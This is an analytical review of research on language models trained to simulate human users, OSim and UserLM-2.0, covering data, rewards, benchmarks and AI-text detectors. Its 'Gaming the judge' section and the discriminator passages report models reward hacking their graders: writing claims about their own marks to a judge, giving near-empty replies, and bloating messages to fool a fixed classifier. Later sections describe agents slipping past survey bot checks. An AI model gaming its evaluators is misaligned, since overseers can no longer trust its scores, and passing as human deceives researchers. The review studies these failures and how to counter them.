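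The collection holds 21.4 million interactions, or about 10 billion tokens. Zhou and colleagues sort the sources into five groups: conversation, social skills such as comforting and negotiating, reasoning about other minds, playing a role, and judging things as a person would.

The total number of training rows is a little misleading, because one dataset of personal preferences, AlignX, supplies 69% of them and the survey answers in SocSci210 supply another 12%. To stop AlignX from dominating, the researchers sampled it at 3% of its natural rate, and they repeated the smallest source about five times. A training run took 4,500 steps of 1,024 conversations each, or about 4.6 million examples. WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and the two OpenAssistant collections together contribute about 279,000 rows, fewer than the 343,951 conversations used to train UserLM-8b.

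Some of the sources also contain fictional or machine-generated behaviour, including film scripts, the television series *Friends*, characters from novels, and conversations in which GPT-4 played both sides. The researchers acknowledge that much of the rest is performed behaviour, typed for an audience. They also filtered out toxic conversations, which probably makes OSim's simulated users politer than real ones.

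### Adding the missing social context

A chat log rarely records who is speaking or what they want. Where a source lacked this information, GPT-5.4 mini wrote a description of two to five sentences for each speaker, covering their role, goal, background and way of talking. About a fifth of the descriptions were detailed and the rest were short.

GPT-5.4 mini received only the first 60% of each conversation and no information about how it ended. Its descriptions therefore contain less hindsight than UserLM-8b's intents, which were based on whole conversations. Some hindsight can remain for earlier messages, because a description based on the first six turns of ten can reveal what the person says in turn three.

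To test whether these descriptions helped, the team trained two copies of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, one with the descriptions and one without, and gave both models descriptions at test time. Perplexity on real human messages was 7.35 for the model trained with descriptions and 8.30, or 13% higher, for the one trained without them. Training without descriptions hurt most in role play (25%) and social skills (16%), and hardly at all in reasoning about other minds (1%).

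That is the right test for a developer who wants to direct a simulator with a description. But the second model had never seen such text before the test, so the result doesn't show that the descriptions taught the first model more about people. Testing the second model without descriptions would help separate the two explanations.

### What the broad training changed

OSim starts from pretrained Qwen3 models, and training on the 62 sources improved their predictions of what people write. The 8B model's perplexity fell from 12.5 to 5.0, compared with 8.4 for UserLM-8b. The comparison favours OSim because the test messages came from the same sources as its training data. The two models also divide text into tokens differently, so their perplexities aren't strictly comparable.

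The model's style changed too. Its median reply was 18 words, compared with 23 for people and 83 for GPT-5.5. Formatting marks such as headings and bullet points appeared in 1.6% of its replies, 2.9% of people's and 23.9% of GPT-5.5's.

The researchers trained five copies of the 0.6B model, each on one of the five groups of data. On any given group, the copies trained on other groups typically had a perplexity 1.5 to 2.7 times that of the copy trained on that group. A model trained on all five groups came close to the best specialist on each. Broad data therefore helped by covering more kinds of behaviour, and what a model learned from one kind carried over poorly to the others. A larger model might generalise better, but these results give little reason to expect OSim to imitate people well in a setting unlike any of its sources.

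### Twenty-three specialists and one student

The second half of the recipe, which I will call task training, has two steps. First, Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert model for each of 23 tasks. Training one model on all the tasks at once had worked less well, because performance on some tasks improved slowly or stopped improving early. Second, they distilled the experts into the broadly trained model by training it to reproduce the experts' outputs. Each expert wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one, which gave 58,702 training examples.

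Where a task has a correct answer, the reward is simply whether the expert got it right. For seven tasks, the expert also learns from written criticism. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, had developed this method a month earlier for a model called Ditto:

1. The model writes several drafts in response to a prompt.
2. An LLM judge scores each draft and explains what was wrong with it.
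3. The model reads the criticism and writes a revised version, which also gets a score.
4. Training compares all the drafts and revisions, and makes the better ones likelier.

For a response with score $r$, the strength of the adjustment depends on

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the average score in the group and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Suppose two drafts score 0.2 and 0.4, and their revisions score 0.5 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.25, so the best revision gets an $A$ of about 1.6 and the worst draft about −1.2. The model learns to write something like the best revision straight away, without needing criticism when it is in use.

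In one training scenario, the judge identifies two faults that a score alone would not have revealed. The model plays a seller who can't accept less than $17.30 from a buyer named Samuel. Early on, the judge says that the seller was dismissive and never offered a deal Samuel could accept. A hundred steps later, the judge objects that the seller's elaborate bonus schemes are too complicated.

Sun and colleagues report that the average on the ten tasks used to test Ditto rose from 0.533 before training to 0.678 after training on scores alone, and to 0.726 after training with written criticism. Criticism also helped with things that barely affect the total score. In simulated social encounters, training on one combined score made the model worse at keeping its character's secrets, and criticism largely prevented this.

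### The results on 23 tasks

Zhou and colleagues call their set of tests the SOUL-Index. The table gives the average score for each group of tasks, out of 100.

| Group | Tasks | OSim | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-8B (assistant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 4 | 67.7 | 56.9 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 52.1 |
| Social skills | 1 | 49.2 | 32.4 | 31.9 | 27.8 | 27.7 |
| Other minds | 4 | 75.5 | 82.5 | 85.8 | 88.8 | 51.5 |
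| Role play | 9 | 63.6 | 68.4 | 66.6 | 65.6 | 44.6 |
| Judging as people do | 5 | 58.4 | 60.1 | 58.3 | 59.3 | 53.4 |
| All tasks | 23 | 64.6 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 64.8 | 48.3 |

OSim's average score is impressive for such a small model. The top four models' averages are too close to rank, since almost every task has only 100 test items and chance could move an average by about a point. OSim is best or tied for best on eight tasks, more than any other model, but it leads by more than one point on only three of them.

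One of the three is on the tests that Naous and colleagues designed for UserLM-8b, where OSim scored 90.1 and the best prompted model scored 72.1. UserLM-8b scored only 37.3, though it had done well on most of these tests in the original study. The SOUL-Index's prompts or scoring probably put it at a disadvantage, so OSim's large lead over earlier specialised simulators is somewhat suspect.

OSim is clearly weaker than the leading prompted models on tests of reasoning about other minds. These tests involve predicting, for example, where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were out of the room, or, in harder versions, what one character thinks another believes. The weakness matters if a simulated user has to keep track of what the assistant knows. However, the tests are scored on correctness rather than similarity to human answers, and people get the harder questions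 wrong too. The social-skills test similarly gives high scores for negotiating well, which many real people don't do.

### How much did the broad data help?

OSim's experts trained on the same families of task that the benchmark tests, often using the benchmark's own training questions, and GPT-5 nano was the default judge in both training and the final test. The prompted models had no such preparation. The test items were new to OSim, so it didn't memorise the answers, but it could learn the format of each task and which answers this judge scores highly.

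The team also measured what each stage contributed to the average.

| Starting model | No further training | Broad training only | Task training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, pretrained | 47.8 | 39.4 | 60.5 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, pretrained | 26.9 | 41.1 | 63.8 | 64.6 (OSim) |
| Qwen3-8B, assistant | 48.3 | 43.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |

Among models with task training, broad training on the 62 sources raised the pretrained 8B model's score by 0.8 points and the pretrained 4B model's by 2.1, but slightly lowered the assistant model's. The model with the highest average in the table had no broad training. Without task training, broad training seems to help the pretrained 8B model but harm the other two. The pretrained 8B model's low starting score of 26.9 may largely reflect trouble following the test instructions, since the pretrained 4B model scored 21 points higher.

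The SOUL-Index therefore gives little support to the idea that broad data makes a better simulator. It may also be a poor test of that idea, because task training can supply whatever the model lacks when a developer has training questions for every task. Broad data should matter more for tasks without training questions.

### An unfamiliar job

Zhou and colleagues tested this on the customer-service tasks in τ-bench, using the User-Sim Index from their earlier comparison with 451 people. OSim had not trained on such conversations, and they gave it no special prompt.

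| Customer | Information | Reaction to errors | Outcome | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, prompted | 86.6 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 76.1 |
| OSim | 88.2 | 93.2 | 74.5 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-8B (assistant), prompted | 74.3 | 80.3 | 70.7 | 71.4 |
| OSim before task training | 83.5 | 76.1 | 64.4 | 67.1 |
| UserLM-8b | 50.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 62.0 |

On the index, OSim scores just below DeepSeek-V3.1, the best prompted simulator in the comparison, and far above the earlier specialised simulators. Its reaction score is almost the same as people's. These results are good evidence that a specialised simulator can work outside its own field, and they answer part of the criticism of UserLM-8b and HumanLM on the same tasks. As with UserLM-8b, though, the reaction score doesn't show that OSim gets annoyed at the right moments.

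The outcome score is a more serious problem. On tasks of similar difficulty, the assistant's success rate with OSim was off by an average of 25.5 points, compared with 11.9 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 14.0 for UserLM-8b. The researchers attribute DeepSeek's small lead to this measure and to the survey, and note that OSim's turn-by-turn behaviour was at least as good. But a company testing an assistant mainly wants to know how often it will succeed, and OSim predicted this less accurately than a simulator whose behaviour was much less human.

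It's also hard to tell which part of the training helped. Task training raised the 8B model's index from 67.1 to 75.4 but lowered the 4B model's from 72.6 to 66.8. The team didn't test a model with task training but no broad training on τ-bench. That comparison would show what the 62 sources contribute to an unfamiliar task.

### Gaming the judge

Zhou and colleagues caught their experts reward hacking the LLM judge in two ways.

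The first was to address the judge directly. In the social-skills task, two characters talk and a judge then rates the conversation on several scales, including how it affected their relationship. The expert began to put claims about its own marks into the dialogue, such as that the relationship score should be perfect. At the worst point, another language model used as a detector found such claims in 20% to 25% of conversations. The team subtracted points whenever the detector found one, and the rate fell to nearly zero.

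The second was to say almost nothing. In a role-playing task and the tasks taken from HUMANUAL, the benchmark behind HumanLM, the judge subtracted points for each mistake. If every reply started with 10 points and lost one per mistake, a detailed comment that captured a person's view but got three things wrong would score 7, while "I'm fine" would score 10. The experts began giving replies such as "I'm okay". The researchers switched to a judge that scores replies against a list of criteria. For HUMANUAL, they also added rewards for matching the length of the real reply and for using some of the same words.

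Both fixes worked on the problems they targeted, but they have drawbacks. The detector used for the penalty may also have been used to measure its success, in which case some of the improvement could come from subtler appeals that the detector misses. Rewarding shared words also brings back some of the word-for-word imitation that Wu and colleagues designed HumanLM to avoid.

A judge that counts mistakes encourages silence, but reward hacking took the opposite form in a Stanford study whose judge rewarded completeness. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3B model to write the next line of everyday conversations. Because the judge scored each line on completeness as well as similarity in meaning to the real one, the model learned to write long, overly accommodating replies full of needless agreement.

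The Stanford team also checked whether a rising judge score meant better imitation. Two people compared each model's lines with the real ones and picked whichever sounded more natural.

| Training | Average log-probability of real replies | Preferred to the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, reasoning first | −10.2 | 0% |
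| Probability of the real reply, reasoning first | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training while the model got worse at predicting what people said. Letting it reason first made this much worse. The judge was the same small model that the team was training, so a stronger judge might have been harder to exploit. The human test covered only 100 conversations, but the model lost every comparison, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

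The last row of the table shows a way to train reasoning without a judge. The model reads the conversation $x$ and writes some private reasoning $z$. Its reward depends on how probable that reasoning makes the real reply $y$. Training raises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log p(y \mid x, z)\right] \le \log p(y \mid x),$$

so it pushes up a lower limit on the probability of what the person really said. Flattery can't raise this reward, and neither can a short, safe reply, because the model is scored on the person's words instead of its own. The method needs a real reply for every training example, however, so it can't score a whole new conversation between a simulator and an assistant.

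Zhou and colleagues report perplexity only for OSim before task training. Measuring it again afterwards would show whether learning from the judge made OSim worse at predicting real people.

### Passing for a person

People can also use a simulator that writes like a person to deceive others. Zhou and colleagues list impersonation, tailored persuasion and fake research participants among the possible misuses of OSim. They ask users to label its output as synthetic, but they have released the model publicly and can't enforce this.

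Detection software offers limited protection. Naous and colleagues say in their ethics statement that current detectors don't easily recognise UserLM-8b's text, and they call for new ones that can. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that two commercial detectors mostly judged text from pretrained models to be human, apparently because they respond to traces of assistant training.

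Researchers who run online surveys have the most immediate reason to worry. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine AI agents complete a survey that 3,242 Americans had also taken. Three of the agents ran on a single computer at no cost beyond electricity. They passed most of the automatic checks, and no check caught every agent. The agents' written answers differed from people's more clearly than their timing or ratings did, and the free agents' written answers differed most.

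None of those agents used a model fine-tuned on human responses. Written answers are the best remaining signal for detecting agents, but specialised simulators are designed to make written text more human. The signal is also weaker than it sounds, because Rilla and colleagues measured how far each agent's average answer was from people's average, and a difference between averages doesn't mean that a researcher could identify one fake answer.

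Estimates still suggest that AI agents make up a small share of respondents on most survey platforms. But *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) concludes that participants already seem to be using AI to answer real research surveys, and that their answers can look plausible enough to escape notice. Such answers could eventually harm simulators too. If they enter the datasets that developers use as records of human behaviour, later simulators will learn to imitate earlier models.

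Impersonating a particular person is a different risk, and it doesn't require a specialised simulator. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Learn to Be You*, turned a person's chat history into reusable written instructions for an AI agent. The instructions preserved communication style and personality as well as facts, and agents that used them reproduced both. Removing private details beforehand mostly hid surface habits of speech but left much of the person's background and personality. However, the 50 people were fictional, and a language model wrote their messages to reveal their traits, so real chat histories are probably less revealing.

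### Consent and personal data

Training a simulator on people's messages creates a privacy risk that ordinary assistant training largely avoids. The simulator learns to write the user's side of the chat, where people mention their names, illnesses and employers.

Zhou and colleagues removed conversations that contained identifying details, as well as near-duplicates, because models memorise repeated text more easily. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that removing identifiers reduces leaks from fine-tuned models but may not end them. A model that doesn't repeat its training text word for word may still reveal the information when someone asks the right question. The OSim team kept most of the speaker descriptions in its test data separate from those in training, which helps to show whether the model has memorised character types, but it reports no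 test of whether the model can reveal a fact about a real person.

Consent also varies across the 62 sources. Participants in PRISM and the social-science experiments agreed to take part in research, and OSim relies on those agreements. People who posted on Reddit or edited Wikipedia made their words public, but few could have expected a model to learn to imitate them. Enron employees wrote their emails to colleagues. A model that blends millions of examples probably does little harm to any one of these people. The harm would be much larger for someone whose own messages a developer used to build a personal simulator.

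### Whose behaviour does OSim imitate?

Zhou and colleagues say that their collection over-represents English-language internet sources and Western cultures, and that a model that imitates average behaviour better may not imitate any particular group better. The 451 people in the τ-bench comparison were all in the United States, so OSim's near-human reaction score is evidence only about people there.

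The team counted 1.09 million distinct profiles in the descriptions of speakers. Each profile is a combination of words for jobs, traits, demographics and ways of speaking, matched against fixed lists. Coverage of jobs is uneven. By the same method, the descriptions mention at least 90% of the sampled job titles in law, education and computing, but only 38% of those in manufacturing, 29% in healthcare support and 18% in personal care. Even the jobs mentioned may be supported by little real behaviour, because GPT-5.4 mini inferred many of the descriptions from a few turns of text.

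The researchers advise treating OSim's output as a baseline rather than as evidence about real people. A developer whose assistant will mostly serve care workers or people outside the West would need to compare OSim with some of those users before relying on it.

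## UserLM-2.0: rewarding a simulator for staying on task and sounding human

Simulators fine-tuned on real messages sound more like users than prompted simulators do, but they tend to leave out more of the task's requirements. In October 2026, Gul and colleagues at Cornell University and Microsoft Research compared the two types on the same 2,000 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most natural of the prompted models, conveyed 79.7% of its goals, but only 10.2% of its conversations passed a test of naturalness. The fine-tuned UserLM-8b conveyed 64.2% of its goals, and 50.2% of its conversations passed.

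The team trained UserLM-2.0, a simulator with 8 billion parameters, using rewards for staying on task and sounding human. It conveyed 88.0% of its goals and passed the naturalness test 71.8% of the time. The rewards clearly made it better at its task, but it is much less clear that they made it sound more human.

### The training data

Like UserLM-8b, UserLM-2.0 first learned to predict WildChat users' messages by supervised fine-tuning. The team used a newer and larger release of WildChat and filtered out toxic conversations, copied templates and anything not in English. They dropped every conversation that mentioned four characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*, to keep one prolific user out of the data. They also removed conversations with only one user message, so the data had no examples of people who ask a single question and leave.

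Of 3.2 million conversations, 199,249 remained. The researchers used 167,625 for fine-tuning and 10,000 for reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the simulator held eight conversations per task, with Qwen3.5-9B as the assistant, and wrote at most six messages in each. The training algorithm then compared the eight conversations' scores.

### The reward

Each conversation's reward is

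$$r = \text{quality} \times (\text{coverage} + \text{naturalness} + \text{termination}).$$

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Quality | 0 if the simulator copies its intent, repeats an earlier message word for word or starts writing the assistant's replies; otherwise 1 |
| Coverage | The share of the task's goals that the simulator conveys, from 0 to 1 |
| Naturalness | 1 if a discriminator thinks the messages are more likely real than simulated; otherwise 0 |
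| Termination | 0.2 for leaving after conveying every goal, −0.2 for leaving earlier, 0 for never leaving |

Suppose the task is to plan a birthday dinner, and it has four goals: get a menu, keep it vegetarian, keep it cheap and get a shopping list. In conversation A, the simulated user types "dinner ideas for mums birthday, no meat", later adds that it can't cost much, and leaves without asking for a shopping list. The discriminator takes the messages for real ones. In conversation B, the simulated user sets out all four goals in a polished paragraph, thanks the assistant and leaves, and the discriminator isn't fooled. The rewards are

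$$r_A = 1 \times (0.75 + 1 - 0.2) = 1.55, \qquad r_B = 1 \times (1 + 0 + 0.2) = 1.20.$$

Conversation A gets the higher reward despite the missing shopping list, because fooling the discriminator earns as much as conveying the entire task. A perfect conversation would score 2.2. If the user in conversation A had sent the same message twice, the reward would be zero, because the quality score multiplies everything else, so the simulator can't make up for a basic error by doing well on the other measures.

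The termination reward is small, but only 32.6% of conversations ended properly in a version trained without it, compared with 82.8% for UserLM-2.0.

### Why the simulator gets a vaguer intent than the judge

The simulator receives only a general intent, much like the ones used to train UserLM-8b, while the language model that judges coverage has the list of goals. If the simulator had the list, it could get a perfect coverage score by paraphrasing each item, and every conversation about a given task would be much the same.

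Gul and colleagues therefore extract the two descriptions separately. In one example, a user asks whether quantum mechanics challenges Einstein's determinism, then what Hawking said about it, then whether any of this matters for philosophy. A language model turns these messages into a list of specific goals, then rewrites the list so that someone who had only the general intent could plausibly arrive at each goal.

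Coverage therefore measures how well a simulator predicts what a person with a certain general aim would go on to ask, not how reliably it passes on instructions. The researchers used the same arrangement for testing, so the fifth of the goals that GPT-5.6 Sol missed may not have been in its instructions. For the same reason, UserLM-8b's low coverage is weaker evidence than it first appears that the model forgets instructions.

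The coverage scores used in training were also rough. On labelled conversations for tasks with at most seven goals, the judge's count of conveyed goals was off by 0.77 on average. The researchers used a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, for the final tests.

### Why the discriminator keeps changing

One way to make a simulator realistic is to list in advance what real users do and reward the simulator for doing it. Phan and colleagues did this for MIMESIS with 13 named behaviours. Gul and colleagues argue that naturalness has too many implicit parts to list, including wording, pacing and how one message follows from another, so they train a discriminator to learn them from examples.

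UserLM-2.0's discriminator is a small classifier with 395 million parameters that reads the intent and the user's messages, but not the assistant's replies. When the researchers included the replies, the classifier could identify every simulated conversation, because the assistant in the simulations wrote differently from the ones in WildChat.

A discriminator that never changes is easy to exploit. In early experiments, the simulator earned the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar failure in a model learning to imitate a stronger chatbot. The model's answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps with a frozen discriminator, but training stayed stable when the discriminator kept learning.

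The researchers therefore retrain the discriminator every 25 steps, on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. Half of this training set comes from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier in training. Without the older half, the discriminator could forget tricks it had learned to catch, and the simulator could start using them again. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes such forgetting and cycling as common failures of adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues had already used a retrained discriminator in DIAL, for simulated users of mental-health support chat.

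To see whether this worked, the team ran every version of the discriminator on conversations from every stage of training. Later discriminators could still identify the simulator's early conversations, and later versions of the simulator could still fool the early discriminators. The simulator's gains against earlier discriminators therefore lasted, but each newly trained discriminator could detect the conversations the simulator had produced up to then.

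### How often a conversation is usable

A simulator could do well on average for both task and naturalness without producing a single conversation that was good at both. To rule this out, Gul and colleagues score each conversation as a whole. They call it valid if it

- has a quality score of 1,
- ends within the turn limit,
- conveys at least 80% of the goals, and
- seems more likely human than not to at least one of three detectors.

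Two of the detectors are classifiers trained on WildChat conversations. The team trains a separate strict classifier for each simulator, to tell it from real users, and a general classifier on all the simulators together. The third detector is Pangram 4, a commercial detector of AI-written text.

| Simulator | Goals conveyed | Conversations ended | Passed as human | Valid | Cost per 100 valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
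| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 82.8% | 71.8% | 46.2% | $0.11 |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 62.5% | 68.2% | 27.8% | $0.19 |
| SFTUser-14B | 60.7% | 66.4% | 40.9% | 14.1% | $2.14 |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 37.5% | 50.2% | 13.0% | $0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 49.8% | 10.2% | 6.7% | $205.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, prompted | 85.8% | 45.5% | 4.9% | 3.4% | $20.89 |
| Real conversations | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 80.2% | – |

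UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations more than three times as often as SFTUser-14B, the best earlier simulator. The supervised version, before any reinforcement learning, scored 27.8% and already had about two-fifths of that lead. UserLM-2.0's training data probably helped, because it came from the same release of WildChat as the test tasks and went through the same filters. SFTUser-14B and UserLM-8b were trained on an older release.

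The large difference in cost comes mostly from the price of generating conversations, rather than the share that are valid. Based on the table, 100 conversations, valid or not, cost about $13.75 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 cents with UserLM-2.0. The UserLM-2.0 figure is an estimate based on what companies charge to run its underlying model, and a developer who has to host UserLM-2.0 might pay more.

Validity falls steeply as tasks get more complicated. The table gives the percentage of valid conversations by number of goals.

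| Goals in the task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-2.0 | 91 | 74 | 50 | 32 | 37 | 24 | 13 |
| Before reinforcement learning | 85 | 58 | 24 | 15 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| UserLM-8b | 50 | 28 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 35 | 11 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Real conversations | 88 | 90 | 76 | 68 | 82 | 79 | 82 |

When given seven goals, UserLM-2.0 still conveyed 79% of them on average, but a conversation is valid only if it passes every test. About 80% of its seven-goal conversations passed the quality check, 66% ended, and 53% passed as human. If these results were independent, about 28% of conversations (0.80 × 0.66 × 0.53) would pass all three tests, and the valid share would be lower if any of those conveyed too few goals.

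The odd rise between four and five goals is probably a side effect of the 80% threshold. With four goals, the simulator has to convey all of them, because three is only 75%. With five, it can miss one and still reach 80%. Real conversations show the same dip at four goals.

On tasks with one goal, UserLM-2.0 scored 91% and real people scored 88%. The higher score doesn't mean the model is more realistic than a person, because the quality check penalises users for repeating themselves, as real people sometimes do. About a tenth of the real one-goal conversations failed this check.

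### Repetition, wordiness and pacing

A language model also labelled which goals each message conveyed, so the team could compare how simulated and real conversations unfold.

| Behaviour | Real users | UserLM-2.0 | Before reinforcement learning | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of a goal that repeat an earlier mention | 38.8% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 41.8–64.9% |
| Messages that only repeat earlier goals | 33.3% | 33.0% | 31.8% | 35.8–57.4% |
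| Messages that convey no goal | 6.9% | 4.3% | 18.6% | 3.6–24.2% |
| Words per goal conveyed (median) | 34 | 59 | 54 | 77–190 |

UserLM-2.0 repeats itself about as often as people do, but it had learned this from imitation before reinforcement learning began. The clearest effect of reinforcement learning was to cut the share of aimless messages from 18.6% to 4.3%. It didn't make the simulator more concise, and UserLM-2.0 still uses about 70% more words per goal than a real user, though far fewer than any prompted model.

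The prompted models also reveal too much too early. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro conveyed 70% to 77% of their goals in the opening message, compared with 56% for real users, even though their prompt told them to split information across turns. UserLM-8b avoided this but had conveyed only 68% of its goals by the end. UserLM-2.0 came closest to the pacing of real conversations and had conveyed 90% of its goals by the end. These figures cover only tasks on which the real user took six turns or fewer.

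This is good evidence that the training improved how conversations develop, because no part of the reward measures pacing directly. But it isn't entirely independent of how the team chose the model, because among the versions saved during training that had high enough coverage, they released the one whose message lengths and numbers of turns were closest to real users'.

### Naturalness rewards that backfire

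To test how much the choice of naturalness reward mattered, Gul and colleagues trained other versions from the same supervised starting point. One had no naturalness reward, and another used a discriminator that was never retrained. Two more used an LLM judge, which rated each conversation from 1 to 5 in one version and guessed which of two conversations was real in the other. The middle three columns show average scores out of 100 from the three detectors.

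| Naturalness reward | Strict | General | Pangram | Passed as human | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| Task rewards only | 6.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed discriminator | 0.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| LLM judge, rating from 1 to 5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 13.1 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| LLM judge, choosing the real one | 1.0 | 4.9 | 23.1 | 24.5% | 7.0% |
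| Retrained discriminator (UserLM-2.0) | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 | 71.8% | 46.2% |

Training with a poor reward for naturalness gave worse results than training without one. The version trained with the fixed discriminator converged on a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that reliably fooled that discriminator but almost nothing else. The versions trained with LLM judges eventually averaged as many as 400 words per message.

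Gul and colleagues conclude that researchers should limit their use of LLM judges to assess naturalness. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because its judge, Qwen3.5-9B, was weak. On a small set of examples, it picked out the real conversation only 71% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its ratings from 1 to 5 were off by 1.2 points on average.

A stronger judge with some safeguards can work. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained an 8B simulator with a judge more than 40 times larger than Qwen3.5-9B. The judge read a person's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one simulated, and gave a score $s$ from 1 (certain that the real one was real) to 7 (certain that the simulated one was). The reward was

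$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}.$$

The researchers capped the reward after early versions learned to exploit the judge, so a reply that seemed far more human than the real one earned no more than one that seemed slightly more human. They also penalised replies that were much longer or shorter than the real one, which would rule out 400-word messages.

When people were asked to pick the real reply in chatbot conversations, they picked the simulated one 57% of the time, compared with 49% for the same model after supervised fine-tuning alone. On Reddit the figures were 50% and 41%. This is better evidence of naturalness than any detector score, though it covers single replies instead of whole conversations. It also shows that an LLM judge doesn't have to ruin a simulator's style. Nobody has compared a judge with a retrained discriminator on the same simulator, so it's unclear whether the judge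 would do better.

### Did reinforcement learning make it sound more human?

The share of conversations that passed as human rose from 68.2% to 71.8% with reinforcement learning, and Gul and colleagues say they improved the simulator's task fidelity without sacrificing its naturalness. Results on the individual detectors were more mixed. The simulator's score rose from 50.7 to 59.2 on Pangram, but fell from 50.7 to 36.1 on the general detector and from 25.3 to 9.4 on the strict one, slightly below UserLM-8b's 12.7.

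The pass rate hides this because a conversation needs to fool only one detector. How much this matters can be worked out from the averages. The strict detector's scores run from 0 to 1, and UserLM-2.0's average was 0.094, so the share of its conversations scoring at least 0.5 can't be more than

$$\frac{0.094}{0.5} = 18.8\%.$$

If only the strict detector were used to judge whether conversations sounded human, at most 18.8% of UserLM-2.0's conversations could be valid, however well they did on the task. The limit would be 50.6% for the version before reinforcement learning, so that version might have a higher share of valid conversations.

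A likely explanation is that the simulator lost some of the assistant habits that Pangram detects and picked up new habits of its own that a newly trained classifier can detect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that updating the evaluator isn't enough if the model and the evaluator only converge on a subtler form of reward hacking. That may have happened here to some extent.

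Every simulator does badly on the strict detector, but a developer may not care about a statistical quirk that only a specialised classifier can detect. The fairest comparison is with the version trained on task rewards alone, which scored as less human than UserLM-2.0 on all three detectors. Training a simulator to stay on task seems to make it sound less natural, and the retrained discriminator prevented much of that loss.

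### How far to trust Pangram

Much of the case for UserLM-2.0's naturalness therefore depends on Pangram, the only one of the three detectors that the team didn't train. Its main weakness here is that it needs at least 50 words to make a prediction (Pangram, 2025), and users write little. The researchers combined each user's messages to get more text, but the combined text is still short in some conversations.

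Other detectors lose most of their power on short text. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested three, each set to wrongly flag about 5% of human writing. The best one caught 59% of AI-written passages of 200 tokens, but only 29% at 100 tokens and 11% at 10. They didn't test Pangram. An independent audit, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram made almost no errors even on passages of 50 words or fewer.

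The results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that text length may still affect the scores of simulated users. Its average Pangram score was 32 on tasks with one goal and 1 on tasks with seven. The detector probably just had less text to analyze on the simpler tasks, since it is hard to see why a model would write so much more like a person about them.

Pangram may also be less accurate on text unlike the prose its developers built it for. In *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026), Pangram 4 caught only 36% of mathematical proofs written by leading models. Half-finished questions typed to a chatbot also differ from ordinary prose. The UserLM-2.0 study had no people judge whether the conversations seemed real, and a small test of that kind would help settle which detector to trust.

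### What validity leaves out

UserLM-2.0 also had an advantage over the other simulators because it was trained on nearly the same measures it was tested on. Training and testing used the same definitions of quality, coverage and termination, and the same model to judge quality. The strict and general detectors were the same kind of classifier as the training discriminator, and were trained on the same collection of real conversations. Qwen3.5-9B was the assistant in both training and testing. Gul and colleagues acknowledge that a good simulator should also respond naturally to much stronger and much weaker assistants, and leave this to future work.

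The judges and detectors read only the user's messages, so none of the scores depends directly on what the assistant wrote. A simulated user should also leave once it has conveyed its goals, whether or not the assistant has met them. A user who accepted a useless answer, or ignored the answers entirely, could therefore still have a valid conversation. This is a known weakness of such measures. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told simulated users to approve broken work, some existing combined scores went up.

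Validity also doesn't measure whether the simulator invents requirements, which UserLM-8b is known to do. Like UserLM-8b, UserLM-2.0 works from a general intent, so it has to make up most of the details. This helps produce varied conversations, but it could spoil a test with a fixed correct answer. The researchers define task fidelity as neither omitting nor contradicting the intent, but they measure only omissions.

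### If only the task matters

A developer who needs a simulated user only to convey a task has little reason to switch from a good prompted model. UserLM-2.0 had the highest coverage, at 88.0%, but Kimi-K2.6 scored 86.1% and GPT-5.6 Luna 85.8%. With seven goals, UserLM-2.0 scored 79% and Luna 78%. Both prompted models also made fewer basic errors, passing the quality check about 99% of the time, compared with 89.8% for UserLM-2.0. Luna's validity was only 3.4%, mainly because just 4.9% of its conversations passed as human.

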